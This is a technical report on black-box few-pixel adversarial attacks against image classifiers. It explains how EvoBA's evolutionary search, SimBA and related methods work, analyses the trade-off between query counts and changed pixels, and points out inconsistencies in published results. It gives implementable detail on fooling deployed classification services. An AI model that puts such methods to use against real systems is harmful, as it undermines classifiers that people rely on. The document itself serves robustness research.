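# Black-box few-pixel (L0) attacks on image classifiers: evolutionary search under a query budget

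## What is a few-pixel attack on a classifier one cannot see inside?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image a class from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every class. A few-pixel attack changes a handful of the image's pixels, often drastically, so that the classifier picks a wrong class. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot inspect the model and has to find the right pixels by sending it altered images and reading the replies. Each image sent, together with its reply, is one query. Queries take time and, on commercial services, cost money, so an attack normally works under a query budget, which limits the number of queries per attacked image. *EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) proposed a very simple evolutionary search as a baseline for this task.

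A classifier is a function F that maps an image to a list of K probabilities, one per class, that add up to one. F_k(x) is the probability of class k on image x, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest F_k(x). A colour image is a grid of pixel positions, each with three numbers from 0 to 1 for red, green and blue, called channel entries. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixel positions and therefore 3,072 channel entries, which F turns into ten probabilities.

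An adversarial example is a misclassified image that is close to a correctly classified one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only with one class that the attacker chose beforehand. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats the untargeted goal as strictly weaker. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 classes instead of just one.

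### What each kind of reply gives away

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses "threat model" to mean the combination of the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model and permitted changes. The attacker's knowledge has three main levels.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute the gradient. One backward pass estimates how a small change to each of the image's 3,072 entries would affect the true class's probability.

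A score-based attacker is a black-box attacker who can read the classifier's probabilities or other confidence scores. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the true class's probability from 0.91 to 0.88. The predicted class stays the same, but the attacker now knows that the change helped and can build on it. Each query tests only one altered image, so it gives far less information than a gradient, but enough to improve the attack by trial and error.

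A label-only attacker ("decision-based" in many papers) sees only the classifier's top label, so a small change that leaves the label at "cat" appears to have no effect. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, call this the most restrictive setting because the attacker cannot see the subtle effect of a small change. They also note that a model's owner can impose it by returning only the top label.

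Attacks that use scores differ in how many they need. Some need the probability of every class, while EvoBA needs only the top class and its probability. This restriction loses little because the top class is the true class until the attack succeeds, so the classifier returns the probability the attacker wants to lower.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the real model. The attacker builds the adversarial image on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the real one. This assumes that the attacker has a suitable substitute rather than a supply of queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, counts transfer attacks as a separate family.

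### Three sizes of a change, and two ways to count pixels

We can measure how close an altered image is to the original in several ways. Let δ be the altered image minus the original, entry by entry. The L0 size of δ is the number of nonzero entries. The L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ size is the largest absolute value of any entry.

Take a 32 × 32 colour image and change two pixels. The first goes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (1.0, 0.5, 0.1), so its differences are +0.8, 0 and −0.8. The second goes from (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.6, 0.2), a difference of −0.4 in blue alone. Three entries differ, so L0 is 3. L2 is √(0.64 + 0.64 + 0.16) = √1.44 = 1.2, and L∞ is 0.8. For comparison, brighten every entry of the same image by 0.02, supposing that no entry runs past 1:

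| Change | Pixel positions | Channel entries (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels recoloured | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Every entry raised by 0.02 | 1,024 | 3,072 | about 1.11 | 0.02 |

The two changes have nearly the same L2 norm but almost nothing else in common. A change that is small in one norm can be large in another, so comparisons between attacks built for different norms need care. Most of the field works with L2 and L∞, and Zheng and colleagues run all their evaluations under those two norms.

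The table also shows a trap. The first change touches two pixel positions but three channel entries, and papers report both kinds of number under the name L0. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, and see little point in letting an attacker alter one colour but not another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, write the same rule as a formula, where i runs over pixel positions and j over the three colours:

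$$\sum_{i} \max_{j=1,2,3} \mathbb{1}[\delta_{ij} \neq 0]$$

Ilie and colleagues instead count entries, meaning individual colour values. Their search overwrites all three colour values at every position it picks, so each position adds 3 to the count. They report an average L0 of 247.3 for one configuration on ImageNet (a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes), which is about 82 pixel positions.

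For any change to a colour image, the number of changed channel entries is one to three times the number of changed pixel positions. Croce and colleagues ran their attack on ImageNet with a limit of 50 under each rule. With 50 positions, a VGG network misclassified 98.2% of the attacked test images and a ResNet 95.8%; with 50 entries, the figures fell to 92.8% and 88.8%. They regard the two limits as different threat models that cannot be compared directly. From here on, this report uses L0 alone to mean channel entries and states any limit by position as a number of pixel positions.

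### Why anyone counts pixels

Researchers usually motivate few-pixel attacks with physical examples. Croce and Hein treat an L0 attack as a test of how a model handles failed pixels, or a large local change such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, give the example of raindrops that reflect the sun on a stop sign. Ilie and colleagues point to graffiti on stop signs and to eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. Dense changes look artificial by comparison, because hardly anything in the world shifts every pixel of a photograph by a tiny, carefully chosen amount.

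The analogy is fair for how much of the image changes but rather poor for the shape of the change. A sticker covers one connected patch, while an L0 limit lets the attacker scatter the pixels anywhere. Croce and colleagues treat patches and frames as separate threat models, and *STROKE* (2026), an attack that uses structured occlusion, distinguishes its setting from unrestricted L0 attacks. Sensor faults also fit badly, because a dead pixel stays in the same place in every photograph, while an attacker picks the most damaging positions for each image. A model could therefore tolerate many random faults and still fail on five chosen pixels. The attacker also sets exact colour values in a digital file after the photograph is taken, whereas a raindrop can only affect the image during capture.

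A change to only a few pixels can still be visible. An L0 limit restricts how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes, and Croce and Hein find that the altered pixels usually have a completely different colour from their surroundings and are easy to see. Modas and colleagues also call such perturbations quite perceptible. Ilie and colleagues describe their own as almost imperceptible, but they judge from sample images, and visibility surely depends on the size of the picture and where the pixels land.

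### The problem the attacker solves

For an image x with true class y, Ilie and colleagues pose the task roughly as follows, here with the range of valid colours written out:

$$\min_{\delta}\; F_y(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{queries} \le Q,\quad \|\delta\|_0 \le \varepsilon,\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{h \times w \times 3}$$

The attacker tries to push the true class's probability as low as possible with at most Q queries and at most ε changed entries, while keeping every colour valid. The last condition matters when each pixel changes by a large amount. Modas and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier against an attack that ignored this condition. The attack fooled the classifier on almost 100% of images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but the rate dropped to 13% once they clipped the colours back into the valid range.

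The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses a low probability for the true class as a stand-in, or surrogate, for it. A lower true-class probability does not always mean a more successful attack. Suppose there are three classes. An altered image that gives the true class 0.40 and the others 0.35 and 0.25 is still classified correctly, while one that gives the true class 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05 is misclassified, even though its true-class probability is higher. With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct answer and one below 1/K guarantees a wrong answer. With 1,000 classes, the answer could be right or wrong for any value between 0.001 and 0.5.

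The search uses the true class's probability because checking only for misclassification would not show whether one failed image is closer to success than another. The attack can still check the predicted class in every reply and stop at the first wrong one, so it never discards a success because of a poor probability score. But it can waste queries by spreading the true class's probability across many rival classes when it only needed to raise one above the rest.

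The margin is a closer surrogate. It is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. Croce and colleagues minimise the margin in their untargeted attacks, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines success as a negative margin. To compute it, the attacker must see the highest score among the other classes as well as the true class's score.

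Some papers set no limit ε and instead look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. This version is suited to finding how many pixels an attack must change in a given image, while a fixed limit is suited to finding how many images an attack can get misclassified by changing at most, say, 50 pixels.

### Why nobody finds the smallest set

There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five pixels in a 32 × 32 image, before choosing their colours. For 50 pixels in a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, the number of ways has 171 digits. An attacker cannot try them all, but a large search space is not necessarily hard to search. If the classifier were linear, each pixel would contribute a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other pixels, and the attacker could rank the pixels by contribution and change the top few.

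In a neural network the pixels interact, so the shortcut fails. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers inputs that are 0 or 1 and asks whether changing at most k of them can flip the output. It proves that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for linear models but is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every case in polynomial time.

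The proof starts from vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of choosing at most k nodes in a graph so that every edge touches a chosen node. A small network shows the connection. It has one input per node, all starting at 0, and one hidden unit per edge that computes max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the inputs for the edge's two ends. The unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when either is 1. The network's answer flips only when every hidden unit outputs 0. Flipping the answer by changing at most k inputs is then the same as covering the graph with at most k nodes, so anyone who could always find the smallest adversarial change could solve vertex cover.

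The difficulty remains even if the attacker knows every weight, and limited queries add to it. But this is a worst-case result, which covers networks deliberately built to encode a graph. The problem may be easier on trained image classifiers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds that the effect of swapping one pixel for another correlates at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the two separate effects, which is close to the additive behaviour that makes linear models easy. This evidence covers only single swaps at points a search had already reached, not whole sets of pixels.

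The set of images the attacker may use is also non-convex. If only one pixel may change, averaging two permitted images that change different pixels gives an image with two changed pixels, which exceeds the limit. A permitted change to a single pixel is large, so a gradient, which describes small changes, can mispredict its effect. Practical attacks are therefore heuristics. The pixel count they report for an image is an upper bound on the smallest number that works, and a failed attack does not prove that no few-pixel change would work.

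### How papers keep score

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds a misclassified version within its limits on queries and changed pixels. The rate means little without those limits, since allowing more queries or pixels can only raise it. It normally counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so it is also lowered by mistakes the model makes without an attack.

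Zheng and colleagues report both the mean and the median number of queries. The two often differ widely because most images need few queries and a few need very many. With 150 pixel positions on an ImageNet network, Croce and colleagues needed a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. In Ilie and colleagues' ImageNet test, the mean was 1,242 and the median 728.5. The mean is the right figure for estimating the total number of queries for thousands of images, while the median indicates how many a typical image needs.

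Mean query counts over successful attacks alone can also mislead. In a hypothetical set of 100 images, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Attack A succeeds on every image, using 50 queries for each easy one and 1,000 for each hard one, for a mean of 430. Attack B uses 60 queries for each easy image and fails on all the hard ones, so its mean over successes is 60. B appears to need about one-seventh as many queries, although it does worse on every image. The medians, 50 for A and 60 for B, rank the two correctly. The means differ so much because A's success rate is 100% and B's is 60%, so B's mean leaves out the hard images.

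## How does a simple evolutionary search choose which pixels to change?

EvoBA makes several copies of an image, changes pixels at random in each, and keeps the copy for which the classifier gives the true class the lowest probability. It repeats this from the kept copy until the classifier gives a wrong answer. In evolutionary terms, the current image is the parent, the altered copies are its children, and the children made in one round form a generation. A child's fitness is one minus the true class's probability, so the fittest child becomes the next parent. EvoBA has only one parent at a time, so it never combines two images as genetic algorithms usually do.

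### The algorithm step by step

Ilie and colleagues present EvoBA as about 20 lines of pseudocode. The attacker supplies an image x with true class k, a query budget Q, an L0 limit ε, the number of positions to change per round (the batch size B) and the number of children per round (the generation size G). The search then runs as follows:

1. Make x the parent and send it to the classifier once. This is the first query.
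2. If the parent already differs from x in ε or more channel entries, or the attack has used Q queries, stop and report failure.
3. Draw B pixel positions uniformly at random. The draw allows repeats, so it can yield fewer than B different positions.
4. Make a child by copying the parent and writing new random values at the drawn positions, uniform over the valid range.
5. Send the child to the classifier. If the top class is no longer k, return the child as the adversarial image and stop. Otherwise record its fitness, 1 − F_k(child).
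6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are G children.
7. Make the fittest child the new parent and go back to step 2.

Apart from the two limits, the attacker sets only B and G. Ilie and colleagues write a configuration as EvoBA(B, G), so EvoBA(1,30) changes one position per generation and tries 30 versions of the change. The attacker doesn't need to tune a step size, estimate a gradient or train a model. Every new colour is valid, so the attack never needs to clip it.

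Suppose the search runs with B = 1 and G = 4 on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the original. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Generation | Position (row, column) | Probability of "cat" for each child | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 20) | 0.88, 0.91, 0.71, 0.86 | third child becomes the parent |
| 2 | (3, 30) | 0.74, 0.73, 0.78, 0.75 | second child becomes the parent |
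| 3 | (14, 17) | 0.66, 0.52, 0.38 | third child's top class is "dog", at 0.47 |

In generation 1, the four children show the same pixel in four different colours, and one of those colours happens to lower the cat probability a good deal. In generation 2, the pixel is in the background, and all four colours raise the cat probability slightly above the parent's. EvoBA has to pick one of them anyway, so the probability goes up from 0.71 to 0.73. In generation 3, the classifier's top class for the third child is "dog", so the attack returns that child without making a fourth. It has used 1 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 12 queries and changed three pixel positions, or nine channel entries.

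### What the steps imply

EvoBA always moves to the best child, even if that child is worse than the parent. Many simple attacks instead use greedy acceptance, keeping a proposed change only if the measured loss improves. EvoBA's pseudocode stores the original image's probability from the first query but never uses it.

How often every child is worse than the parent depends on G, the number of children per generation, and on the share of random changes that help. If each change independently has a 5% chance of lowering the true class's probability, this happens in 60% of generations with G = 10 and in 21% with G = 30. If half of all changes help, it almost never happens. Being forced to accept a worse child can occasionally free a stuck search, but it also adds a pixel that weakens the attack.

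That pixel normally stays changed, because no step in the algorithm restores an original colour. A later draw may happen to pick the same position, but it only replaces the colour with another random one. In the example, the final adversarial image still includes the background pixel changed in generation 2, although that change made the attacker's position worse. Restoring the pixel might well leave the image classified as a "dog", and one query would be enough to check. EvoBA returns the image without making that query, whereas some other few-pixel attacks swap or restore pixels during the search.

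The search changes all three colour values of a position together, each to its own random number, a detail missing from the pseudocode. Ilie and colleagues attribute their best results to this and suggest that the reason is "inter-channel transferability", meaning that where the classifier is sensitive to one colour, it is probably sensitive to the other two. They report no run that changes single channels, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Each changed position adds three to the L0 count, even if only one of the colour changes affected the classifier. A limit on pixel positions would count all three as one change.

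The top class and its probability are enough for this untargeted search, but a targeted version would need more. Ilie and colleagues expect to build one by changing the fitness function, and the obvious new fitness is the probability of the target class. A service that reports only the top class and its probability would not return that value until the target was already the top class.

Read literally, EvoBA's pseudocode picks pixels at random and uses selection only to choose their colours. It draws the positions once per generation, before it makes any children, so the G siblings differ only in colour. If the classifier is insensitive to those positions, the attack still uses G queries on them and changes the pixels anyway.

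### What the released code does differently

RobustCheck (2024), a Python package by EvoBA's first author, includes an implementation of EvoBA that the package's documentation identifies as the published attack. The package came out more than two years after the paper, so its code may differ from the code that produced the paper's results.

Like the pseudocode, RobustCheck's code overwrites every channel of a position, never restores an original value, and takes the new parent only from the latest generation. But it draws the positions separately for each child. With B = 1 and G = 30, one generation tries 30 random colours at up to 30 different positions, so selecting the best child chooses the position as well as the colour, though only from a small random sample.

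Whether siblings share one position or each draw their own could make a large difference. Suppose the classifier is sensitive to 10% of an image's positions. If siblings share a position, 90% of generations land on an insensitive one. If each of 30 children draws its own, at least one lands on a sensitive position in 96% of generations. Ilie and colleagues needed only about six changed positions per CIFAR-10 image on average, which weakly suggests that the search compared positions as well as colours. Both versions use the same number of queries and change the same number of pixels per generation, so the paper's tables would count these the same way for either version.

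The code also differs from the pseudocode in when it stops. It sends the whole generation to the model as one batch and then checks only the fittest child for success, so it can discard a child that already fools the classifier. Suppose the attack in the example had made its fourth child in generation 3, and the classifier had given it 0.36 for "cat", 0.33 for "dog" and 0.31 for "frog". The third child is already classified as "dog", with "cat" at 0.38. The fourth has a lower "cat" probability but is still classified as "cat", so the code would select it and continue. The pseudocode would have stopped at the third child. The code can miss a success this way only when the true class's probability is below one half and the remainder is spread over several other classes, so it is probably uncommon.

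To make this check, the code calls the model again on the fittest child. RobustCheck's *EvoStrategy* page defines the query count as the sum of the generation sizes, which leaves out these repeated calls. They add about 10% to the number of calls at G = 10 and about 3% at G = 30. The method doesn't need them, since an attacker could store the earlier reply, but anyone metering a paid service while running the package would see the higher number.

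The package limits the number of generations, by default to 100. This indirectly limits the number of changed pixels and the number of queries, neither of which has its own limit.

### How queries turn into changed pixels

A search this regular has an almost fixed exchange rate between queries and pixels. Let t be the number of generations and c the number of colour channels, 3 for a colour image and 1 for a greyscale one. If the attack queries every child, it uses one query for the original and G for each generation:

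$$\text{queries} = 1 + G\,t$$

Each generation moves to a child that differs from its parent at B positions, and each position has c entries. If no position comes up twice, then

$$L_0 = c\,B\,t = \frac{c\,B\,(\text{queries}-1)}{G}$$

Every changed position therefore costs G/B queries, whether it helped or not. EvoBA(1,30) pays 30 queries per position.

The formula is approximate. The real L0 is slightly smaller than the formula's value if positions repeat or random colours happen to equal the original ones. It is slightly larger if the attack stops partway through the last generation, as in the pseudocode, because the attack has changed the last B positions without querying all G children. That excess is always less than c·B. In the cat example, the formula gives 3 × 11 / 4 = 8.25 entries and the true number is 9.

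The formula is linear, so it should hold for averages over many images as well as for single runs. Ilie and colleagues report the average number of queries and the average L0 for eight configurations. They attacked ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the older, much smaller LeNet on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

| Data set | (B, G) | Mean queries | L0 from the formula | Reported mean L0 |
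|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | (1,30) | 178.56 | 17.76 | 17.67 |
| ImageNet | (1,15) | 1,242.4 | 248.28 | 247.3 |
| ImageNet | (1,20) | 1,412.51 | 211.73 | 211.03 |
| MNIST | (1,10) | 301.4 | 30.04 | 29.32 |
| MNIST | (1,20) | 549.4 | 27.42 | 26.88 |
| MNIST | (1,40) | 894.2 | 22.33 | 21.92 |
| MNIST | (2,20) | 312.6 | 31.16 | 30.72 |
| MNIST | (2,30) | 265.4 | 17.63 | 38.6 |

Seven of the eight rows fit to within 2.5%, and the three colour rows to within about 0.5%. The small shortfalls are about the size that chance repeats would produce. Thirty random draws from MNIST's 784 positions repeat an earlier position about 0.5 times on average, which accounts for most of the gap in the (1,10) row. On ImageNet, repeated positions are rare, but a random colour can match the old one. If colours have 256 levels, this happens to one entry in 256 and would reduce 248.28 to 247.31.

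The reported L0 is below the formula's value in all seven rows. If the experiments had stopped at the first successful child, as the pseudocode does, the reported L0 should be above that value, by about 1.5 entries on CIFAR-10 if success is equally likely at each child of the last generation. The experiments therefore probably queried whole generations, as the released code does. The fit also shows that practically every generation added a new position. If the attack had often kept the old parent because no child was better, it would have used queries without changing pixels, and the reported L0 would be well below the formula's value.

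The averages reported in the (2,30) row, 38.6 changed pixels and 265.4 queries, cannot both describe runs of EvoBA(2,30) as the paper defines it. With two positions per generation and one channel, changing an average of 38.6 pixels takes an average of at least 19.3 generations. That would use more than 550 queries on average, even if every run stopped at the first child of its last generation. The row therefore can't be used to judge the effect of B or G.

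The medians for ImageNet (1,15) have the same problem. A median of 728.5 queries implies a median L0 of about 145.5, but Ilie and colleagues report 200. The means for this configuration are consistent with each other.

Sample outputs in RobustCheck's documentation provide an independent check. One, on the *Usage* page, covers 13 images, with a median of 211 queries and an L0 of 21, and a maximum of 751 queries and an L0 of 75. In both pairs, L0 equals (queries − 1)/10. Another, in the README, covers 698 images, with a median of 151 queries and an L0 of 15, and a maximum of 1,831 queries and an L0 of 181. The medians fit the same formula, and the largest L0 is two entries short of the predicted 183, which a few repeats or coinciding colours would explain. B = 1 and G = 30 give this one-to-ten ratio on colour images, as do B = 1 and G = 10 on greyscale ones. The example call printed beside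 these outputs has B = 10 and G = 160 and cannot have produced them, since the number of queries after the first would then be a multiple of 160.

### The pixel limit ends the search before the query budget does

Queries and changed pixels increase together, so an attack with limits on both reaches one first, which in Ilie and colleagues' tests is the pixel limit. On CIFAR-10 they allow an L0 distance of 100 and 2,000 queries. Each generation of EvoBA(1,30) changes three more entries, so after 33 generations the parent differs from the original image in 99 entries and the search can continue. The 34th generation raises the count to 102 and the search ends, after 1 + 34 × 30 = 1,021 queries. The remaining 979 queries go unused unless some draws repeat earlier positions, which would rarely add more than a generation or two.

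| Data set and (B, G) | L0 limit | Query budget | Queries used when L0 reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,30) | 100 | 2,000 | about 1,021 |
| ImageNet (1,15) | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 5,011 |
| ImageNet (1,20) | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 6,681 |
| MNIST (1,10) | 100 | 5,000 | about 1,001 |
| MNIST (1,40) | 100 | 5,000 | about 4,001 |

On MNIST, repeats are common enough to add some 7% to the last column, which still leaves even EvoBA(1,40) short of 5,000.

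The paper's bound on the number of queries hides this because it omits a factor of c. The paper gives the bound as the smaller of εG/B and Q, which are 3,000 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, so the query budget appears to be the limit that matters. Because ε counts channel entries and B counts positions, the first term should be εG/(cB), which is about 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

All of Ilie and colleagues' EvoBA runs succeeded, so none reached either limit. On CIFAR-10, the 100% success rate means that the attack succeeded on all 2,000 sampled images within roughly 1,000 queries each, a stronger result than the stated budget suggests. If the attack had failed on an image, raising the query budget alone would not have helped, because the attack would already have reached the pixel limit. An attacker who wanted to use all 2,000 queries would have to raise G. At G = 58 on CIFAR-10, or G = 29 on ImageNet, the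 attack would reach both limits at about the same time.

### What a larger generation buys

A larger G gives each generation more candidates, so the best child is usually better and the attack needs fewer generations, which means fewer changed pixels. But each generation uses more queries, so the total number of queries falls only if the number of generations shrinks faster than G grows.

On MNIST, with B = 1, raising the number of candidates per generation from G = 10 to G = 40 cut the average number of generations only from about 30 to 22, and the changed pixels from 29.3 to 21.9. The average number of queries rose from 301 to 894. Each generation made about a third more progress, but the attack used three times as many queries to change a quarter fewer pixels, or around 80 extra queries for each pixel avoided. Some diminishing returns are inevitable, because the best of 40 random attempts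 is usually only somewhat better than the best of 10, which is already fairly good.

The ImageNet rows show the same trade-off, but a more favorable one. Raising G from 15 to 20 increased the queries by 14% and reduced the changed entries by 15%. However, these averages come from only 50 images, a few of which needed very many queries. If the standard deviation of the query counts is about equal to their mean, which their strong skew makes likely, the standard error of each average is around 175 queries, and the two averages differ by 170. The direction of the trade-off is plausible, but the ratio of added queries to removed changes could easily be quite different on another 50 images.

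Lowering G has the opposite effect, up to a point. At G = 1, the single child always becomes the parent, so the attack writes random colours on random pixels without any selection. It uses up one position per query and reaches its pixel limit almost at once. Ilie and colleagues warn that too little exploration can keep the attack from succeeding within its limits. RobustCheck's *EvoStrategyUniformUntargeted* page lists 10 to 100 as the usual range for G, though the package's own example uses 160.

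Selection also affects how strongly the pixels change. Dividing the L2 size by the square root of the number of changed entries gives a typical change per entry. From the MNIST averages, this is about 0.68 at G = 10, 0.69 at G = 20 and 0.71 at G = 40, on a scale where 1 is the step from black to white. Uniformly random new values would give at most 0.58, and only on pixels that were fully black or white before. Selection therefore favors children with unusually large changes, slightly more so in larger generations. The total L2 size still falls as G rises, from 3.69 to 3.33, because fewer pixels change. Neither effect is an explicit objective of the search, which favors large changes because they tend to disrupt the classification more.

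### What a larger batch buys

B works a bit like a learning rate, the step size in ordinary neural network training, as Ilie and colleagues also point out. With a larger B, each generation moves further from its parent, so the attack needs fewer generations. But EvoBA evaluates the B changes together. If changing one pixel in a pair helps the attack a lot and changing the other does nothing, EvoBA still keeps both changes.

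In the MNIST rows with G = 20, going from B = 1 to B = 2 cut the average number of queries by 43%, from 549 to 313, but raised L0 by 14%, from 26.9 to 30.7 pixels. That is a good trade-off for an attacker with a tight query budget.

The same trade-off is available without changing B, however. EvoBA(1,10) and EvoBA(2,20) have the same ratio of B to G, so both use ten queries per changed pixel. Their results were also similar, at 301 queries and 29.3 pixels for (1,10) and 313 queries and 30.7 pixels for (2,20). With 200 test images, a difference of this size is no reason to prefer either. These results suggest that the ratio B/G sets the balance between queries and pixels, and that raising B and G together improves neither. But two configurations on one data set are weak evidence for a general rule, and the only other row with B = 2 is the one with contradictory figures.

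The two configurations differ in waiting time. An attacker can send all the children of one generation at once, because they do not depend on each other, but must wait for the replies before creating the next generation. EvoBA(1,10) took about 30 rounds per digit and EvoBA(2,20) about 16. If the classifier handles 20 images as quickly as 10, the larger batch halves the running time for the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, EvoBA(1,30) needed about six rounds per image, and Ilie and colleagues measured 1.91 seconds per image on a laptop without a graphics processor.

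Sending a whole generation at once uses more queries because the attack can't stop at the first success. If exactly one of 30 children in the last generation fools the classifier, sending them one by one would save 14.5 queries on average, or 8% of the mean query count on CIFAR-10. The pseudocode's stopping rule is therefore better than the released code's when queries are scarce but time is not.

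### Keeping L0 low without minimising it

EvoBA's fitness function does not count changed pixels, although Ilie and colleagues describe EvoBA as an attack that minimises L0. Between two children, EvoBA always selects the one with the lower true-class probability, and both normally have the same number of changed pixels. L0 is used only in the limit ε, which ends a search that has gone on too long. The attack still changes few pixels, on average six of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

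The sparsity comes from starting with the clean image, adding only B positions at a time, and stopping as soon as the classifier is wrong. L0 is c·B times the number of generations, so a search that finishes quickly is sparse. This works well when a few early changes have most of the effect, but less well on difficult images, where the attack adds pixels for many generations and keeps all of them, including those that no longer matter once a better one is added.

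An attack that minimised L0 would have to keep querying after its first success. For instance, it could restore the changed positions one at a time and keep each restoration that leaves the classifier's answer wrong. One such pass would take about six queries on top of 179 for the average CIFAR-10 image, and about 82 on top of 1,242 for the average ImageNet image under EvoBA(1,15), which has 82 changed positions. Ilie and colleagues do not report such a pass, so we cannot tell from their L0 figures how many of the changed pixels the attack needed.

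## How do SimBA and AutoZOOM search without gradients?

Ilie and colleagues compare EvoBA with two earlier attacks, SimBA and AutoZOOM. Both are designed to keep the L2 size of the change small, rather than the number of changed pixels. SimBA tries one small step at a time and keeps the steps that lower the true class's probability. AutoZOOM uses queries to estimate the gradient, which a white-box attacker could compute directly, then moves the image along that estimate.

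### SimBA keeps the steps that help

SimBA is short for "simple black-box attack", and Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, fit it into fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker chooses a step size ε and a set of directions. A direction is a pattern of changes, with one number for each channel entry of the image. The directions must be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The search then runs as follows:

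1. Query the original image and record the true class's probability.
2. Pick a direction q at random from those not yet used.
3. Query the current image plus εq. If the true class's probability falls, keep the change and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, query the current image minus εq, and keep that change if the probability falls.
5. If neither sign helps, leave the image as it was and return to step 2.

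Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "cat" probability of 0.90. SimBA adds 0.2 to the red value of one pixel, which raises the probability to 0.91. It then tries subtracting 0.2 instead, which lowers the probability to 0.87, so it keeps that change. In the next direction, adding and subtracting 0.2 give 0.88 and 0.89, both above 0.87, so SimBA discards that direction after two queries. The attack stops when the image it has kept is misclassified.

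Trying both signs makes sense because a classifier's probabilities are often close to linear over small steps. If adding a pattern raises the true class's probability, subtracting it will probably lower it. SimBA greedily keeps only steps that lower this probability, so an unhelpful direction uses two queries but doesn't change the image, whereas an unhelpful generation in EvoBA does.

### Why the L2 size cannot exceed √T·ε

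Let α_t be the amount of direction q_t that SimBA adds at step t, which is ε, −ε or 0. After T steps the total change is the sum of the α_t q_t. When we square its length, every product of two different directions vanishes because they are at right angles, and each direction's product with itself is 1:

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2=\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t q_t\Big\|_2^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T\varepsilon^2$$

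The L2 size is therefore at most √T·ε, and exactly √A·ε if SimBA kept A of the T steps. Clipping colours to the valid range can only reduce it. The proof relies on SimBA using each direction at most once, because adding the same direction repeatedly could make the size grow in proportion to T instead of √T.

Guo and colleagues use ε = 0.2 and allow up to 10,000 steps in untargeted attacks, which limits the L2 size of the perturbation to 20. Their successful attacks on ImageNet had an average L2 size of 3.98, which an attack reaches after keeping (3.98 / 0.2)² ≈ 396 steps.

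Under the same bound, halving ε allows four times as many steps at the same L2 size, but the attack then needs more queries. Guo and colleagues find that the true class's probability falls almost linearly with ε on average, and conclude that the attack isn't very sensitive to the choice of ε. But the number of queries can be sensitive to it. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, tested a SimBA variant that takes its directions from a substitute model. Raising its step size to 2 cut the median number of queries on a VGG network from 117 to 15.

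### Single colours or smooth waves

The simplest set of directions is the pixel basis, in which each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. SimBA never reuses a direction, so every step it keeps adds one to L0. With a fixed step of 0.2, the average L2 of 3.98 on ImageNet implies a mean L0 of at least 396, because the mean of the squares is never below the square of the mean. Guo and colleagues describe this version as an L0 attack, but the fixed step suits L2 better. A colour value can change by up to 1, and an attacker who wanted to change as few values as possible would take larger steps.

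SimBA can also use a cosine basis, taken from the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG compression. Each direction is a wave pattern across the whole image. SimBA starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, which are broad, smooth patterns, and adds another 1/32 whenever it runs out of directions. On an ImageNet classifier, 98% of randomly sampled low-frequency directions lowered the true class's probability when either added to the image or subtracted from it, compared with 73% in the pixel basis. The average drop was also steeper.

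Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. That fits the cosine basis, where about half of the first tries should succeed and nearly every direction ends in a kept step. In the pixel basis, the figure can only mean queries per direction tried. If 73% of directions help, at least 27% need a second query, so SimBA uses at least 1.27 queries per direction tried and at least 1.27 / 0.73 = 1.74 per kept step. Ilie and colleagues' run of SimBA on CIFAR-10 used about 2.1 queries per changed entry.

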